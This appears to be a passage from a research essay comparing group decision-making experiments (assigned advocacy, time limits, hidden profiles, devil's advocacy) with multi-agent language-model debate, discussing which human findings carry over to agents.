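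Greitemeyer and colleagues tried a form of assigned advocacy. Each member of a three-person group argued for each of three options in turn, whatever they thought themselves, over four separate tasks. These groups discussed more information than groups that talked freely, and with practice they brought up more unshared facts, meaning those that only one member knew. However, their decisions did not improve significantly with practice. Raising more unshared facts ought to help, since *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the amount of unshared information discussed was the only part of the discussion that affected decision quality. To change the final choice, a rule may have to do more than bring a few additional facts into the discussion.

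### How a time limit could matter

None of these experiments varies only the time limit, but they suggest which groups a limit would affect. In the pilot experiment, which had no time limit, groups whose members agreed at the start talked for 15 minutes on average, and groups whose members disagreed talked for 26. A 20-minute limit would therefore cut short the typical discussion in the groups that started out disagreeing, which were more successful, but not in the groups that started out agreeing.

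Groups that stop early would also hear fewer unshared facts. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that groups raise more of these facts later in a discussion, once they have gone through what everyone knows. Groups benefit from this only if they keep talking after members find that they agree, and many don't. One group in the pilot experiment exchanged preferences, found that all three matched and decided without mentioning a single fact about the candidates.

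### What carries over to language models

Language model agents probably don't lose ideas while waiting their turn, as people do. An agent writes only when the program calls it, so a delay between calls has no train of thought to interrupt. Brainstorming research and the comparisons of debate with voting both find that working separately is often better than working together, but the two findings need different explanations.

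Forgetting is also less of a problem for agents, because their information stays in their prompts, whereas people in the pilot experiment had to memorise theirs and then discuss it without their sheets. A program could require every agent to list all its facts before anyone states a preference, a rule that failed with people but might work with agents. Agents don't get tired or worry about their careers, although telling them about their relationships with one another can change how readily they agree.

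Both people and models tend to conform and are strongly influenced by early opinions. Xu and colleagues call the pattern in their agents "strikingly similar" to the human one, but similar behavior can have different causes. Some models even move away from verdicts they have just read, so a rule that limits the first speaker's influence on people may do nothing for a team of such models.

The gains from pooling information are the hardest to reproduce in multi-agent debate. If every agent is a copy of the same model with the same prompt, there is no hidden profile to solve. Repeated runs may bring up different facts or methods, but they draw on the same training. A program can give agents different documents, but it can usually give every agent all of them instead. That would recreate the full-information condition, in which every group of people chose the right pilot. Rules for sharing information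 therefore matter most when the material is too long for one agent to read or when agents are not allowed to see each other's sources.

Experiments on devil's advocacy resemble debate among identical agents more closely, because they usually gave every member the same information. Greitemeyer and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from individuals considering a problem from several sides, since written objections also help people working alone. If that is true of models, a single agent that argues against its own answer could gain as much as a team with an assigned opponent.

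The difference between sincere and assigned dissent may depend on what agents know about each other. Unless the prompt mentions it, an agent can't tell whether another agent chose its position or was assigned it. Researchers could repeat the compensation experiment with models, changing only the description of the objection's author. Such descriptions can matter, since models gave up correct answers more often when told that they had written the opposing argument themselves.
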